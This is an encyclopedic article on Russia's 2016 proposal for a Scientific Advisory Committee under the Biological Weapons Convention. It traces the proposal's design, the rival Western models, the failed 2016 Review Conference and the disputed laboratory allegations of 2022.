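# Russia's proposal for a Scientific Advisory Committee under the Biological Weapons Convention

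## The Convention's lack of a scientific body and Russia's first initiative, to 2015

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons. In April 2016 Russia proposed creating a Scientific Advisory Committee, a group of experts who would follow developments in biology and advise the treaty's members, known as States Parties. The Convention had no standing scientific body then and still has none, though delegations in Geneva are negotiating one. The proposal followed a much larger Russian initiative, which grew out of negotiations that collapsed in 2001.

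### What the Convention provides

The treaty entered into force in 1975. It was the first multilateral disarmament treaty to ban a whole category of weapons, and by August 2015 it had 173 States Parties, according to UN Geneva's *Biological Weapons Convention Meeting of Experts to Convene in Geneva* (2015). It has no verification system (agreed procedures, such as declarations and inspections, for checking that members comply). *BWC Parties Prepare for Review Meeting* (Horner, 2016) points out that the treaty also has no international organisation to check compliance, unlike the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

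The Convention has a few short articles instead of an organisation. Article V commits States Parties to consult one another and cooperate when a problem arises over the treaty. Under Article VI, a state that suspects a breach may complain to the UN Security Council, which may then investigate. Article VII obliges the other States Parties to help a state if the Council decides that a violation has put it in danger. Article X gives States Parties a right to the fullest possible exchange of materials, equipment and knowledge for the peaceful use of biology, and many developing countries think the richer ones have neglected their obligations under it. Article XII provides for conferences to review how the treaty is working, taking into account new scientific and technological developments, but nobody is permanently responsible for identifying those developments.

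The Convention's articles on investigation also have little institutional support. The UN Secretary-General has a separate mechanism, dating from the 1980s, for investigating alleged use of biological or chemical weapons, but it relies on experts and laboratories that governments lend. Russia emphasized this weakness in a July 2016 paper on mobile medical units, *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*.

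The Review Conference, which meets roughly every five years, makes the substantive decisions. From 2012 to 2015 the states parties also held two five-day meetings a year, a Meeting of Experts in the summer and a Meeting of States Parties in December. The Seventh Review Conference set the terms for these meetings in 2011, and the United Nations' *Report of the Meeting of Experts* (2015) reprints them. The annual meetings could reach conclusions only by consensus, so any state could block a conclusion. Three regional groups share the posts: the Non-Aligned Movement and Other States, which is the largest, the Western Group, and the Eastern European Group, to which Russia belongs. The chair rotated among the groups each year, and the Eastern European Group was responsible for nominating the President of the 2016 Review Conference.

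The secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit, is a small office inside the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs and had three posts at the time. In *The 2014 Meeting of Experts* (CBW Events, 2014), one of a series of daily reports from the meetings, Richard Guthrie recalled that States Parties had failed in 2011 to agree on raising the number to five. By August 2014, two of the three staff members had left or were leaving.

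### The failed protocol and the chemical weapons model

States Parties had tried to fill these gaps in the 1990s. A group of government experts spent 1992 and 1993 examining possible verification measures, and in 1994 a Special Conference set up an Ad Hoc Group, open to all States Parties, to work on a legally binding instrument. Its mandate covered four subjects in particular:

- definitions and lists of biological agents
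- confidence-building measures, the annual forms in which states report on laboratories, biodefence programmes and vaccine plants
- a system to promote compliance, with verification measures where appropriate
- measures to put Article X into effect

From 1995 to 2001, the Group worked on a protocol, a treaty to supplement the Convention. Inspection visits were among the hardest issues. In 2001 the Bush administration rejected the draft and the talks collapsed. That December, the United States also tried at the last minute to end the Group's mandate, and delegates had to suspend the Fifth Review Conference for a year, according to *Days of Future Past*, an August 2014 post by the disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders on the blog The Trench. When delegates returned in November 2002, they settled for annual meetings, and the Group's mandate remained in force but went unused. Zanders also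 recalled that Russia had not strongly supported the draft until it became clear that the United States would block it.

The April 2001 text of the draft protocol already had a provision on scientific advice, in Article 16, paragraph 22(g). The Russian Federation's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (2016), the April working paper that proposed the Committee, cited this provision and the equivalent clause of the Chemical Weapons Convention. That clause is the legal basis for the Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the chemical treaty from The Hague.

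The Board enables the OPCW's Director-General to give member states and their governing bodies specialised scientific advice. It began work in 1997 with 20 members, and in 2004 the member states enlarged it to 25 to widen its geographical spread and range of expertise. Temporary working groups each study a single subject. In August 2014, the OPCW presented BWC delegates with a report from the Board on the convergence of chemistry and biology. The subject was relevant to the BWC because the Convention covers toxins, which are poisonous chemicals that living things produce.

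Russia wrote in 2016 that it had taken lessons from the Board's work into account. But the Board works for a Director-General, and the BWC has none, so a committee modelled on the Board would need someone else to set its questions and receive its answers.

### Four and a half hours a year

The BWC had no scientific body, but in 2011 its Seventh Review Conference made developments in science and technology an agenda item at both annual meetings from 2012 to 2015. The meetings were to review discoveries open to hostile use and discoveries that might help the treaty, for example in disease surveillance and diagnosis. They were also to cover laboratory risk management, codes of conduct, the education of scientists and relevant work in other international bodies. Each year also had a special subject, such as the production, dispersal and delivery of biological agents in 2015.

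In its April 2016 paper, Russia complained that these arrangements left only about 4.5 hours a year for the review. It did not explain how it calculated the figure. The timetable nominally allowed somewhat more, but the order of magnitude is right. In 2014, science had one day of the August meeting and part of an afternoon in December. On the August day, delegations and guests gave more than twenty statements and presentations, on topics including gene drives, botulinum toxin and a student genetic engineering competition.

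Nobody had the task of assessing what the speakers said, a defect that more hours would not also have fixed. The chair of the 2015 Meeting of Experts gathered extracts from the statements into an annex, which the meeting noted was not agreed and had no status. In December the States Parties reported that advances in the technologies under that year's special subject needed further discussion. Guthrie remarked in CBW Events' *The 2015 Meeting of States Parties* (2015) that this text did not refer to anything said or done on the subject all year. Earlier drafts had mentioned the need for a dedicated science review process, but this was removed during the negotiations.

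At a meeting of science academies in April 2016, some participants valued the arrangement for putting scientists and diplomats in the same open meeting, but speakers repeatedly raised the case for a dedicated advisory process (InterAcademy Partnership, 2016).

Other states had made the case before Russia did. In 2011 Australia, Japan and New Zealand submitted a paper on an annual review process. In August 2014 Switzerland called for new arrangements, and Iran, on behalf of the non-aligned states, suggested a possible review mechanism. Delegates mentioned an advisory board as one form it could take. Pakistan wanted States Parties to lead any such review. The European Union went further in November 2015 with a common position that allowed for a standing science advisory function inside the Implementation Support Unit. Russia's paper acknowledges ideas that States Parties had put forward since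 2006. In 2014 and 2015, however, Russia sought something much broader than a science review.

### The questionnaire and the plan for an organisation

In May 2014 the Russian Foreign Ministry asked States Parties, in its *Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Questionnaire* (2014), whether they favoured strengthening the Convention through a legally binding protocol, under the 1994 mandate, even if not all of them were to join it. They could answer this single question with yes, yes with conditions, no for the time being, or no.

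On 4 August Russia told the Meeting of Experts that 28 states had replied and that only three of the replies were negative. This is thinner support than it sounds. Zanders put the response rate at about 17 per cent and observed that Russia appeared to treat both "no, but this may change" and silence as degrees of encouragement. Russia also listed the United States as a respondent, but the US delegation told the same meeting that it had not replied because it saw the exercise as a return to past disagreements. Russia may have counted an oral refusal, since it spoke of "written and verbal" replies. By December, Guthrie noted in BWPP's *The 2014 Meeting of States Parties* (2014), Russia could name 40 respondents and said that most of them wanted the Convention's shortcomings addressed, which is a milder wish than wanting a protocol.

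The plan came out on 5 August, at a side event where the Russian diplomat Vladimir Ladanov led the discussion. The protocol would create an Organisation for the Prohibition of Biological Weapons, with a conference of its members, an executive council, a committee on peaceful cooperation that Russia had taken from the old draft, and an equivalent of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board to monitor and report on science. Russia therefore had a scientific body in mind two years before the working paper, as one organ of a full treaty organisation. Hart's *Biological arms control*, a chapter of the 2015 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, listed the seven areas the protocol was to cover: investigations of alleged use, investigations of suspicious outbreaks, peaceful cooperation, assistance, confidence-building measures, national implementation, and developments in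 science and technology.

Russia's proposal left out verification of facilities, and Ladanov explained why in an exchange with Zanders beneath the blog post. He wrote that the hard problem in the BWC is to establish whether thousands of laboratories and plants with both peaceful and military potential are doing anything prohibited, and that negotiators could not take this up because it was politically, not scientifically, impossible. The political obstacle was chiefly the Obama administration, which held that the treaty could not be effectively verified and would not revive the talks. Russia maintained that it still wanted a verification mechanism, and later called for one again. "Removing verification from our negotiations proposal was a difficult choice to make," a Russian official told Horner in December 2015, adding that Moscow had done it in the hope of a breakthrough.

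Zanders was not sure that this was the full explanation. He reasoned that several Russian agencies must have cleared the note, and asked whether any of them would have accepted intrusive inspections. No published evidence settles the question.

He objected more concretely to the rules for investigations. Only a state that had been attacked could request one, and investigators could work only on its territory. Under the Secretary-General's mechanism, any state can request an investigation inside another, which matters most when a government has lost control of the site or is itself the suspect. Ladanov replied that such challenge investigations might do more harm than good without routine inspections, and that leaving them out allowed investigations to start quickly, with no need for safeguards against abuse. He added that if a government used biological weapons on its own soil, other states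 could still go to the Security Council under Article VI. That answer is weak because any of the Council's five permanent members, including Russia, can veto an investigation.

They also disagreed about membership. Zanders feared that an optional protocol would create two diverging regimes, with the small secretariat attached to neither. Ladanov replied that the 2001 protocol would also have produced two tiers of obligation, and that states had found this acceptable at the time.

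### The draft decision of 2015

In August 2015 the Russian Federation turned the idea into a draft decision for the Eighth Review Conference. An open-ended working group would begin meeting in Geneva in 2017 and draft proposals, by consensus, for a legally binding instrument. The draft no longer mentioned the new organisation, and it reduced the seven areas to six by dropping the investigation of suspicious outbreaks. On science, it included only "measures for monitoring developments in areas of science and technology relevant to the Convention". In 2014 Russia had suggested that negotiations might start without everyone's agreement, but a decision of the Review Conference needed consensus, and therefore American consent.

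Armenia, Belarus and China joined as co-sponsors of a revised version that December. It still left out verification and still allowed only the affected state to trigger an investigation, but it expanded the science item, which had previously covered only monitoring. Under the revised item, quoted in Hart's *Biological arms control* for the following yearbook, the working group would take up measures for considering the implications of scientific developments and for "agreeing in that regard appropriate steps" to make the Convention work better.

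Reactions over the two years ranged from warm to dismissive. Hart recorded some positive response in 2014 among non-aligned delegations and from Australia, New Zealand, Sweden and Switzerland. That December, however, Australia called the proposal a possible "positive catalyst" for fresh thinking but said it would prefer a more practical approach. The United States, without naming Russia, described any new negotiations as a formula for years of inaction. Cuba, by contrast, objected that partial measures were no substitute for a comprehensive instrument. Guthrie immediately saw that a protocol without verification risked disappointing the many governments that considered verification the purpose of strengthening the treaty, while still failing to win over the United States, which would not discuss it. Guthrie added that cynics might connect the timing with the state of world politics. Ukraine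 and Russia did argue over Crimea at the December 2014 meeting, where Ukraine said it had lost an anti-plague station there and Russia accused it of politicising the meeting. They had a similar exchange that afternoon in the session on science.

By the end of 2015, Russia and the United States disagreed less on substance than their tone suggested. The Russian official who wrote to Horner saw "a very good degree of convergence" with an American paper that sought a stronger secretariat and annual meetings with power to take decisions. A State Department official acknowledged that some things in the Russian-led text deserved attention, though not through a legally binding mechanism. A Review Conference could create a science committee by a simple decision, without a new treaty. Four months later Russia proposed such a committee in a working paper, which described it as in line with Russia's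 earlier efforts and referred in particular to the science item of the December draft.

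## The 2016 working paper: members, powers and reports

Russia put its plan to the Preparatory Committee for the Eighth Review Conference, which met in Geneva on 26 and 27 April 2016. Most of the Russian Federation's *Proposal for the establishment of a Scientific Advisory Committee* (2016) consists of a draft decision, terms of reference for the new committee, and rules of procedure, which the Review Conference could have adopted in November after filling in some blanks.

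### Members

Russia suggested 20 members and put the number in square brackets, which usually means a figure is open to negotiation. The three regional groups would appoint the members for five years, by consensus within each group. Russia left the groups' shares blank, but a footnote cited the General Committee, a steering body at BWC conferences, as a precedent. That committee also has 20 members, and by custom the non-aligned states hold 10 seats, the Western Group 6 and the Eastern European Group 4. Under the same split, the non-aligned states would have chosen half of the advisory committee's members. The footnote also mentions that the chemical weapons treaty's advisory board has 25 members, so a larger body was also possible.

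Candidates had to be citizens of States Parties and eminent in a relevant field. Russia listed research institutions, universities, biotechnology companies, and "defence and military organisations" as places they might come from. Once appointed, they would serve "in an individual capacity as independent experts". Scientists from a defence ministry's laboratory know a great deal about what could be made into a weapon, but it is not obvious how they could act independently when their employer may have a strong interest in the Committee's conclusions. The draft has no rule on conflicts of interest.

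Three groups choosing separately might also have nominated 20 virologists. To guard against this, Russia wanted the President of the Review Conference, the Hungarian ambassador György Molnár, to liaise with the groups, and a second person to advise him on the range of expertise, though neither could have rejected a nominee. For the second role it suggested someone from Spiez Laboratory in Switzerland, citing the country's neutrality, its role as host of the meetings and the laboratory's good professional reputation.

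The weakest provision allowed the Committee to start work only after all three groups had appointed their members, and Russia included no deadline or fallback. Russia and Ukraine both belong to the Eastern European Group and had already quarrelled over Crimea at BWC meetings. Either could have vetoed the other's candidate, and a deadlock over the group's four seats would have prevented the other sixteen members from starting work.

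### Powers

The Committee's main job was to assess developments in science and technology and report on them to States Parties. Russia took the seven subjects from the agenda that the Seventh Review Conference set in 2011: hostile uses of new discoveries, the benefits of those discoveries for the Convention, risk management, codes of conduct, education, the work of other international bodies, and any other relevant development.

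The Committee would also report on particular subjects when States Parties asked, and give advice and recommendations to help them review the treaty at Review Conferences. For narrower technical problems, States Parties could set up temporary working groups of scientists, on their own initiative or at the suggestion of the Committee's Chair. A Committee member would lead each group.

The draft would not have allowed the Committee to inspect a laboratory, investigate an outbreak or an alleged attack, judge whether a state was complying with the treaty, or require a government to supply information. The last of the seven subjects is broad enough to include almost any scientific question, but not the conduct of states.

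### Reports, money and duration

The Committee would report every year to "a body representing States Parties", and in 2021 it would produce a combined report for the Ninth Review Conference. The Eighth Review Conference was to identify this body when it decided what meetings to hold after 2016. The body would also request special reports and create working groups.

Members would adopt reports by consensus. They would also try to agree on conclusions and recommendations, and if they failed, the report would record minority views "as appropriate". Read literally, these rules would let a member who disputed a conclusion block the whole report, even if it recorded that member's dissent.

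States Parties would fund one committee session a year as part of the cost of their joint work programme. Other sessions and all working group meetings were to be held at no extra cost to them. The Implementation Support Unit would run a trust fund for donations and provide administrative support, although Russia did not propose adding to the unit's staff of three. Russia had complained that science got too little time, but it did not specify how long the annual session would last. Observers could attend only with the Chair's written permission.

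The arrangement would run from 2017 to 2021, when the Ninth Review Conference would evaluate it. This made the plan easier to accept, since a sceptical government would be agreeing only to a trial. But it also meant that all members' terms would end together and that a single state could prevent renewal.

### Following one question through the system

Suppose that in 2017 a government became worried about a new method of building viruses from synthetic DNA and wanted the Committee's opinion.

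1. **Appointments.** The Committee has to exist first. Any state can block consensus in its own regional group, and one group without appointments is enough to stop the Committee from starting.
2. **The request.** The government has to persuade the body that represents States Parties to ask the question. If that body works by consensus, as BWC meetings do, any State Party can refuse. There is a way round this, because the Committee can take up a relevant development by itself. Its members would still have to adopt an agenda, and the draft has no voting rule for that.
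3. **The working group.** If the question needs specialists, States Parties have to approve a working group, which gives each of them another chance to object. The Chair then picks the specialists from names that governments and Committee members put forward. Somebody also has to volunteer the money.
4. **The report.** The working group adopts its findings by consensus, and the Committee adopts the annual report that contains them in the same way. One expert could hold up either text.
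5. **The decision.** States Parties consider the report and decide what to do, presumably by consensus again. In 2016 they disagreed about whether annual meetings should be able to take decisions at all. If not, the matter would wait for the Review Conference in 2021.

Because the Committee would meet only once a year, even a question nobody objected to would probably take about a year to answer. Governments hold most of the vetoes, while the experts are free mainly to choose their own subjects and record dissent. Without those two provisions, the Committee would only draft texts for diplomats.

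### How Russia presented the plan

Russia introduced the Committee at a lunchtime side event on 26 April. Ladanov (2016), the diplomat who had defended the earlier Russian initiative, described the Committee in *Russian side event* as a combination of elements that had already worked in other international forums. He added that Russia had met all three regional groups a week earlier and was very satisfied with their response.

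He put most weight on control by States Parties. The Committee would report directly to a meeting of States Parties, which would decide on follow-up action, "if any", and the process would be "owned, driven and fully controlled by States Parties". This also showed who Russia wanted to receive the reports, which the working paper did not specify.

Ladanov also promised that the Committee would hear "regional perspectives" on science, and insisted that such perspectives exist. The claim is reasonable if it means that a country with frequent outbreaks and few laboratories may well see the risks and benefits of a cheap diagnostic technique differently from a country with a large biotechnology industry. With shared funding, experts from poorer countries could also attend. But the promise of regional perspectives is hard to reconcile with the promise of independence. If members are there to voice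 their region's view, they are closer to delegates than to independent experts, and Ladanov did not explain how they would be both.

The Committee was second on the programme that day, after a proposal for mobile biomedical units that two officials from Russia's public health agency had come to present. The Russian Federation's *Operationalising mobile biomedical units to deliver protection against biological weapons* (2016) proposed international teams of epidemiologists and microbiologists who would ordinarily help countries deal with natural epidemics. The teams would also bring medical help to a state under biological attack, and could investigate an alleged attack if the Security Council decided on an investigation.

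Russia modelled the units on its own anti-epidemic teams, which date from 1963. It said these teams had worked in more than 118 emergencies, including the Ebola epidemic in Guinea, where they ran two laboratory modules and trained over 100 local medical staff. It described the cost of the new units as very modest but gave no figure. According to *Nations Debate How to Review BWC* (Mackby, 2016), Belarus, China and Cuba supported a working group on the idea, while other delegations questioned the units' cost and capabilities and thought they might duplicate the work of the World Health Organization (WHO). Russia therefore wanted the Convention to have an investigative arm in 2016, but it kept that function separate from the scientific one.

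### The rival designs

To address the same problem, the United States proposed that technical experts from States Parties contribute to each year's work. According to Mackby, the main difference from the Russian plan, with its fixed list of seats, was that any country could take part. Nobody would have needed to select members, and no regional group could have delayed the start.

Guthrie, reporting on the April debate in BWPP's *Preparing for the Eighth Review Conference* (2016), noted the objection that some governments could not afford to send experts, so a meeting open to everyone might in practice exclude poorer countries. A small committee would be cheaper and more flexible, but choosing its members could have political implications. Russia's plan to pay for a session from the common budget dealt with the cost of sending experts better than the American plan did, but that budget was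 hardly secure, because States Parties then owed about $400,000 in contributions from several years.

The United Kingdom, which also submitted a paper, wanted a better review of science. Hart recorded that it also attached importance to biosecurity education and to the oversight of selected research in universities and industry. Finland, Norway and Sweden jointly argued for an "active review process". The British, Nordic and American papers all have "process" in their titles, while Russia's has "Committee". This is weak evidence, since a process can include a committee, but it fits a difference in emphasis. None of the papers defended the old arrangements, but the Western ones began with the work that needed doing, while Russia's began with an institution.

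The science academies compared the proposals at a roundtable in Geneva, also on 26 April. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, listed it from 10.00 to 17.30, so it overlapped with Russia's event. Experts from 13 countries attended. IAP's *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention*, the summary of the meeting, records no clear preference between a limited committee and an open meeting, although the project was partly funded by British and American government bodies, which might have favoured the American model. One group of participants thought a committee would be more consistent and understand the policy background better, but would have to work to find enough expertise. They thought an open meeting would attract more expertise but be harder to keep to a task. Another group warned that agreeing on a consensus report in an open meeting would take too much time away from discussion, which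 supports Russia's case for a committee.

On several matters the participants were close to the Russian draft. They wanted the advisers to serve States Parties and not the secretariat, they saw a use for temporary working groups, and both groups wanted reports to record disagreement. They departed from it on three others:

- **Selection.** One group broadly agreed that technical expertise should be the main basis of membership. Russia also required expertise, but it gave the choice to political blocs.
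- **Outside bodies.** Participants thought it important to involve the WHO and the international organisations for food and animal health. Russia's draft mentioned such organisations as a subject of study and otherwise left their attendance to the Chair.
- **Staff.** There was support for a dedicated official to link scientists and diplomats, at about the cost of four days of interpreted meetings. Some participants thought a good Chair would do instead.

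Participants also observed that governments can use prolonged technical discussion to put off a political decision, and this applies to all the designs.

### From the July reissue to the November collapse

Russia issued a second revision of its proposal for the Scientific Advisory Committee on 4 July 2016. On the same day it reissued its paper on the mobile units, correcting little more than typing errors. When the Preparatory Committee met again in August, Russia still proposed a committee of 20 members from the three regional groups.

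In the August discussion, other delegations praised a Swiss paper that set out where the various proposals agreed and differed. Russia suggested that the states with proposals meet and try to write a joint one. India pointed out that countries without a paper might also have an interest, and Molnár agreed that any such talks should be inclusive. Guthrie noted in his report for BWPP that no delegation spoke against reviewing science. He also expected the subjects discussed that day to be decided as part of a package rather than individually, and this linkage turned out to matter more than the differences between the designs.

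By then Russia was giving more public attention to the mobile units than to the Committee. It held a side event on them in August, and in October it submitted a separate draft decision to set up a temporary working group on them. UNODA (2016) listed a Russian presentation of that draft on 9 November, during the Review Conference, but no Russian event on the Committee. The Committee paper already contained a draft decision, so the lack of a new one does not show that Russia had lost interest in the Committee.

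The Review Conference met from 7 to 25 November and failed over a different issue, Iran's insistence that States Parties return to negotiating a legally binding instrument of the kind they had abandoned in 2001. China and some of Iran's fellow non-aligned states also wanted those talks but, according to the Arms Control Association, did not make them a condition for further work between Review Conferences. Russia had said in August that it would like a verification protocol but would not pursue one because it understood that the United States would not agree. Iran held out, which was enough to block agreement under the consensus rule.

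Zanders described the last day of the conference in The Trench's *BTWC 8th RevCon Final Document*. Around midday a meaningful result still seemed possible. By four in the afternoon it no longer did, and for a while even the survival of the Implementation Support Unit was in doubt. Many non-aligned countries blamed Iran in their closing statements without naming it. Zanders, who had taken part in four Review Conferences, could not remember so much direct criticism of a non-aligned country by other members of the group.

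States Parties kept the Unit, with no additional staff, and the annual Meeting of States Parties. They lost the summer Meeting of Experts, where most of the discussion of science had taken place, so they left the conference with less scientific review than before. They did agree on a final declaration, although Hart mistakenly wrote that they had not. Duncan (2017), then a minister of state at the British Foreign Office, told Parliament that they had agreed on one, and the final document of the BWC Ninth Review Conference reproduces its paragraph 77, a request that the next Review Conference take account of new scientific developments.

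Delegates therefore neither voted down Russia's Committee nor chose the American alternative. It is impossible to know whether the Swiss effort would have produced a compromise if the wider package had survived. The subject could now be discussed only at the next annual meeting. According to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Report of the Meeting of States Parties* (2017), States Parties were to meet for up to five days from 4 December 2017 and try to agree on what to do until the next Review Conference.

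## Laboratory allegations and the Ninth Review Conference, 2017 to 2022

In December 2017 States Parties restored the summer meetings they had lost a year earlier. They agreed to hold five Meetings of Experts a year from 2018 to 2020, including a two-day meeting on science and technology. Its roughly twelve working hours largely resolved Russia's complaint that science got only 4.5 hours a year, but there was still nobody to assess what the speakers said. Each meeting could only send a factual report, "including possible outcomes", to the annual Meeting of States Parties, and every delegation had to agree to the text.

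### The expert meetings

Russia does not seem to have pushed hard for the Committee at first. Guthrie covered both days of the 2018 science meeting for BWPP, in *MX2* (2018) and *MX2 wraps up scientific developments, look to MX3 on national implementation* (2018), and did not mention the Committee. Russian delegates spoke about codes of conduct and held a lunchtime event on synthetic biology.

Russia pushed harder for the committee in 2019. A Russian presentation on how the country reviews science ended with a call for a new advisory body. Then, as delegates were adopting the meeting's report on 2 August, Russia proposed an amendment saying that the meeting "recommends to establish the Scientific and Advisory Committee". Russia relied on the phrase about possible outcomes. Guthrie reported in BWPP's *The conclusion of MX2 and a look to MX3 on national implementation* (2019) that some delegations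 opposed the idea itself, while others feared that every future report would require a long negotiation over recommendations. Russia withdrew the amendment. The chair, a Belarusian diplomat, recorded it, without naming Russia, in a summary that had no agreed status.

Several delegations would have accepted a more neutral endorsement of a structured review, according to the same summary, which is reproduced in the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Report of the 2019 Meeting of Experts* (2019). Delegations broadly agreed that such a review needed geographical diversity, a wide range of expertise, enough funding and protection from political influence. Iran was the main sceptic. Some delegations also warned against simply copying the chemical weapons board, and some would consider a science body only alongside progress on other parts of the treaty.

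The disagreement was mostly about who should take part, and it did not divide Russia from the West. Germany, with the Netherlands, Sweden and later Chile, proposed a forum of 21 experts drawn from the three regional groups, which was very close to Russia's committee of 20. The United States and the United Kingdom had wanted any State Party to be able to send experts, as had Finland, Norway and Sweden in their joint paper of 2016. Sweden therefore backed both models within three years.

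*Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Revill, Anand and Persi Paoli, 2021), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, surveyed all 183 States Parties. Only 42 replied, so the results are no more than indicative. Of those 42 states, 39 called a review mechanism important or essential, 23 preferred limited participation and 12 preferred some form of open participation. Some states regard open participation as a matter of principle, which makes it harder to negotiate over.

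The pandemic delayed the 2020 meetings until August and September 2021. Before they began, Guthrie predicted in CBW Events' *MX1 on cooperation and assistance* (2021) that States Parties would end up with a hybrid model. Few governments had committed to a particular model, which he thought might be a good sign.

### The allegations and the replies

Well before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russia was accusing the United States of running biological weapons laboratories near Russian borders. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) noted increasingly confrontational Russian statements in 2018, especially about Georgia. After the invasion, Russia focused its accusations on Ukraine.

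Russia's case starts from a 2005 agreement between the US Department of Defense and Ukraine's health ministry that allowed the Pentagon to help the ministry with "cooperative biological research" and related work on dangerous agents. In a paper on the United States for a consultative meeting in 2022, Russia wrote that documents obtained during its military operation pointed to American breaches of the treaty. In its questions to Ukraine for the same meeting, it referred to more than two thousand pages of evidence and called the network of laboratories across the former Soviet Union a direct threat to its security.

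Delegates argued over these claims in April 2022 at the Preparatory Committee for the Ninth Review Conference, as Guthrie describes in BWPP's *The Preparatory Committee so far and a look toward the second session* (2022). Russia maintained that the types of pathogen under study indicated a military programme, and that staff had destroyed samples when the fighting began. The United States and Ukraine denied the allegations. France pointed out that the WHO had recommended destroying pathogens in the war zone, and Ukraine said it had asked the WHO to visit the facilities. China backed Russia's call for more disclosure and asked for clarification because one American document mentioned 26 supported laboratories in Ukraine and another mentioned 46. The United States responded that it had no biodefence facilities abroad apart from hospital laboratories serving personnel on its military bases.

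Under Article I, states may work with dangerous pathogens unless the agents are "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. A public health laboratory in a country with anthrax or haemorrhagic fevers has good reason to keep samples of them, and funding from a foreign defence ministry does not by itself change that. To prove a breach, Russia needed evidence of a non-peaceful purpose, such as production on a scale that diagnosis or vaccine research could not explain.

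Guthrie reported that several independent analysts with decades of experience of such allegations had examined the material Russia published and concluded that it did not support the allegations. At the April meeting, experts familiar with peaceful research programmes saw nothing in it inconsistent with peaceful work. These specialists could judge only the published material. Russia had also sent governments some 200 pages that were not public, though people described them as similar to what it had shown the Security Council. Guthrie also recalled that a few past allegations had looked political but later proved correct, and he wanted this one examined under Article V, the treaty's consultation procedure.

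Russia invoked Article V in summer 2022. The Formal Consultative Meeting held a brief procedural session in August and its main session in September, with 89 States Parties taking part. It was not publicly broadcast and has no summary record, so outsiders can follow the argument only through the papers that governments chose to publish. The meeting ended without consensus on an outcome, the only likely result because Russia, Ukraine and the United States each had to agree to any finding.

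Russia then complained to the Security Council under Article VI and submitted a draft resolution to set up an investigative commission of the Council's fifteen members. The Council rejected it on 2 November 2022. Only China joined Russia in voting for it, while the United States, the United Kingdom and France voted against and the other ten members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, so this one would have failed even without the vetoes. The abstentions do not amount to a finding that the allegations were false.

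In April 2023 a commission of both houses of Russia's parliament completed a report repeating the accusation that the United States had run a military biological programme in Ukraine. Russian delegations have continued to raise the subject at BWC meetings.

### The package of December 2022

In November 2021, before the invasion of Ukraine, Russia proposed the Committee alongside a working group on strengthening the treaty, mobile medical units and a mechanism for investigating breaches under Article VI (Russian Federation, 2021). It also wanted a protocol with effective verification, but thought negotiations unlikely because of "the unyielding position of one of the delegations", evidently the United States.

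A year later, on the eve of the Ninth Review Conference, Russia asked for the protocol outright. General Igor Kirillov, who commanded Russia's nuclear, biological and chemical protection troops and had presented many of the laboratory allegations, called for new talks that would include verification, according to TASS's *Russia proposes protocol to BWC, taking into account biology findings*. American policy was also shifting. Guthrie noted in CBW Events' *The Ninth BWC Review Conference* (2022) that the US delegation used the term "verification measures" positively for the first time in many Review Conferences. This shift weakened the reason Russia had given in 2014 for leaving verification out of its plans.

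Russia put its requests together in a two-page working paper dated 12 December, four days before the conference ended. In the Russian Federation's *Proposals to Improve Biological Security and Enhance Confidence-Building Measures* (2022), it asked States Parties to:

- resume negotiations on a legally binding protocol, with lists of pathogens, toxins and equipment and an effective verification mechanism
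- add a form to the confidence-building measures on "Biological defence research and development conducted outside the national territory"
- extend the existing form on vaccine plants to animal vaccines
- create a Scientific Advisory Committee
- create mobile biomedical units, which would also investigate alleged use of biological weapons

Russia introduced these with a list of seven challenges. Four, including COVID-19 and the spread of animal diseases, are uncontroversial. The other three concern laboratories abroad: research on potential warfare agents, the transfer of dual-use research to other countries, and, in the areas where such laboratories operate, worsening disease and the removal of dangerous strains. Russia did not name the United States or Ukraine, but any delegate would have recognised the accusation against them.

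The paper describes the Committee in two sentences. Russia wanted the Committee to assess relevant advances in science, "ensuring broad geographical representation among its members and their equal rights", and suggested for the first time that it might also propose improvements to the format of the confidence-building measures. The paper includes none of the detailed arrangements proposed in 2016, such as the 20 seats and appointments by consensus within each regional group.

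Russia may have dropped the regional groups because, under the 2016 rules, one member of the Eastern European Group could have kept any Russian scientist off the Committee. At the opening of the conference, Russia announced that that member had blocked its nominations for conference posts. Russia left the group and declared itself a regional group of one, with the same standing as the others, although States Parties continued to share out the posts among the three existing groups. The phrase "equal rights" may be a response to the blocked nominations, but Russia did not explain it, and it could equally refer to scientists from poorer countries.

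### A separate group on investigations

Russia made its main proposal on investigations in a different paper, dated 7 November, five days after the Security Council vote. The Russian Federation's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC)* (2022) observed that States Parties have never agreed how an investigation under Article VI should start or proceed, and proposed a Group of Governmental Experts to write the procedures. Russia had been suggesting such a group since before the war. The group would meet in Geneva for two weeks a year, work by consensus, and report to the Tenth Review Conference. Its members would be government experts, whereas Russia had wanted the Committee's members to serve as individuals, and neither body had any role in the other's work.

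Russia was right that the procedures are missing. The dispute is over its premise that only the Security Council may initiate an investigation of a breach, including the use of biological weapons. When Russia presented the idea in April, some delegations objected that this would make every inquiry subject to the veto. As BWPP recalled, the UN Secretary-General's separate mechanism began with a General Assembly resolution in the early 1980s because the Council could have blocked an investigation, and in 1984 the Secretary-General sent specialists to Iran on his own authority. Under Russia's reading, the Council might ask the Secretary-General to investigate, but even with better procedures, a permanent member accused of using biological weapons could veto the request.

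### Is the Committee connected to Russia's accusations?

The texts contain some links between the laboratory allegations and the Committee proposal. Russia presented the whole December package as a way to ensure "full compliance" with the treaty and to make national biological programmes more transparent. It wrote that the Committee might redesign the reporting forms, and in the same paper it asked for a form on the kind of work it accused the United States of hiding.

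As in 2016, Russia did not propose that the Committee should judge compliance, and it gave the Committee no part in the mobile units' investigations. If the Committee kept the consensus rule of 2016, a single American or Ukrainian member could stop it from endorsing Russia's claims. A critic might still suspect that Russia wanted a scientific body to lend authority to those claims, for instance by studying the risks of military research abroad. Guthrie's report of the April discussion, where Russia reintroduced its proposal for the Committee, mentions no objection on these grounds.

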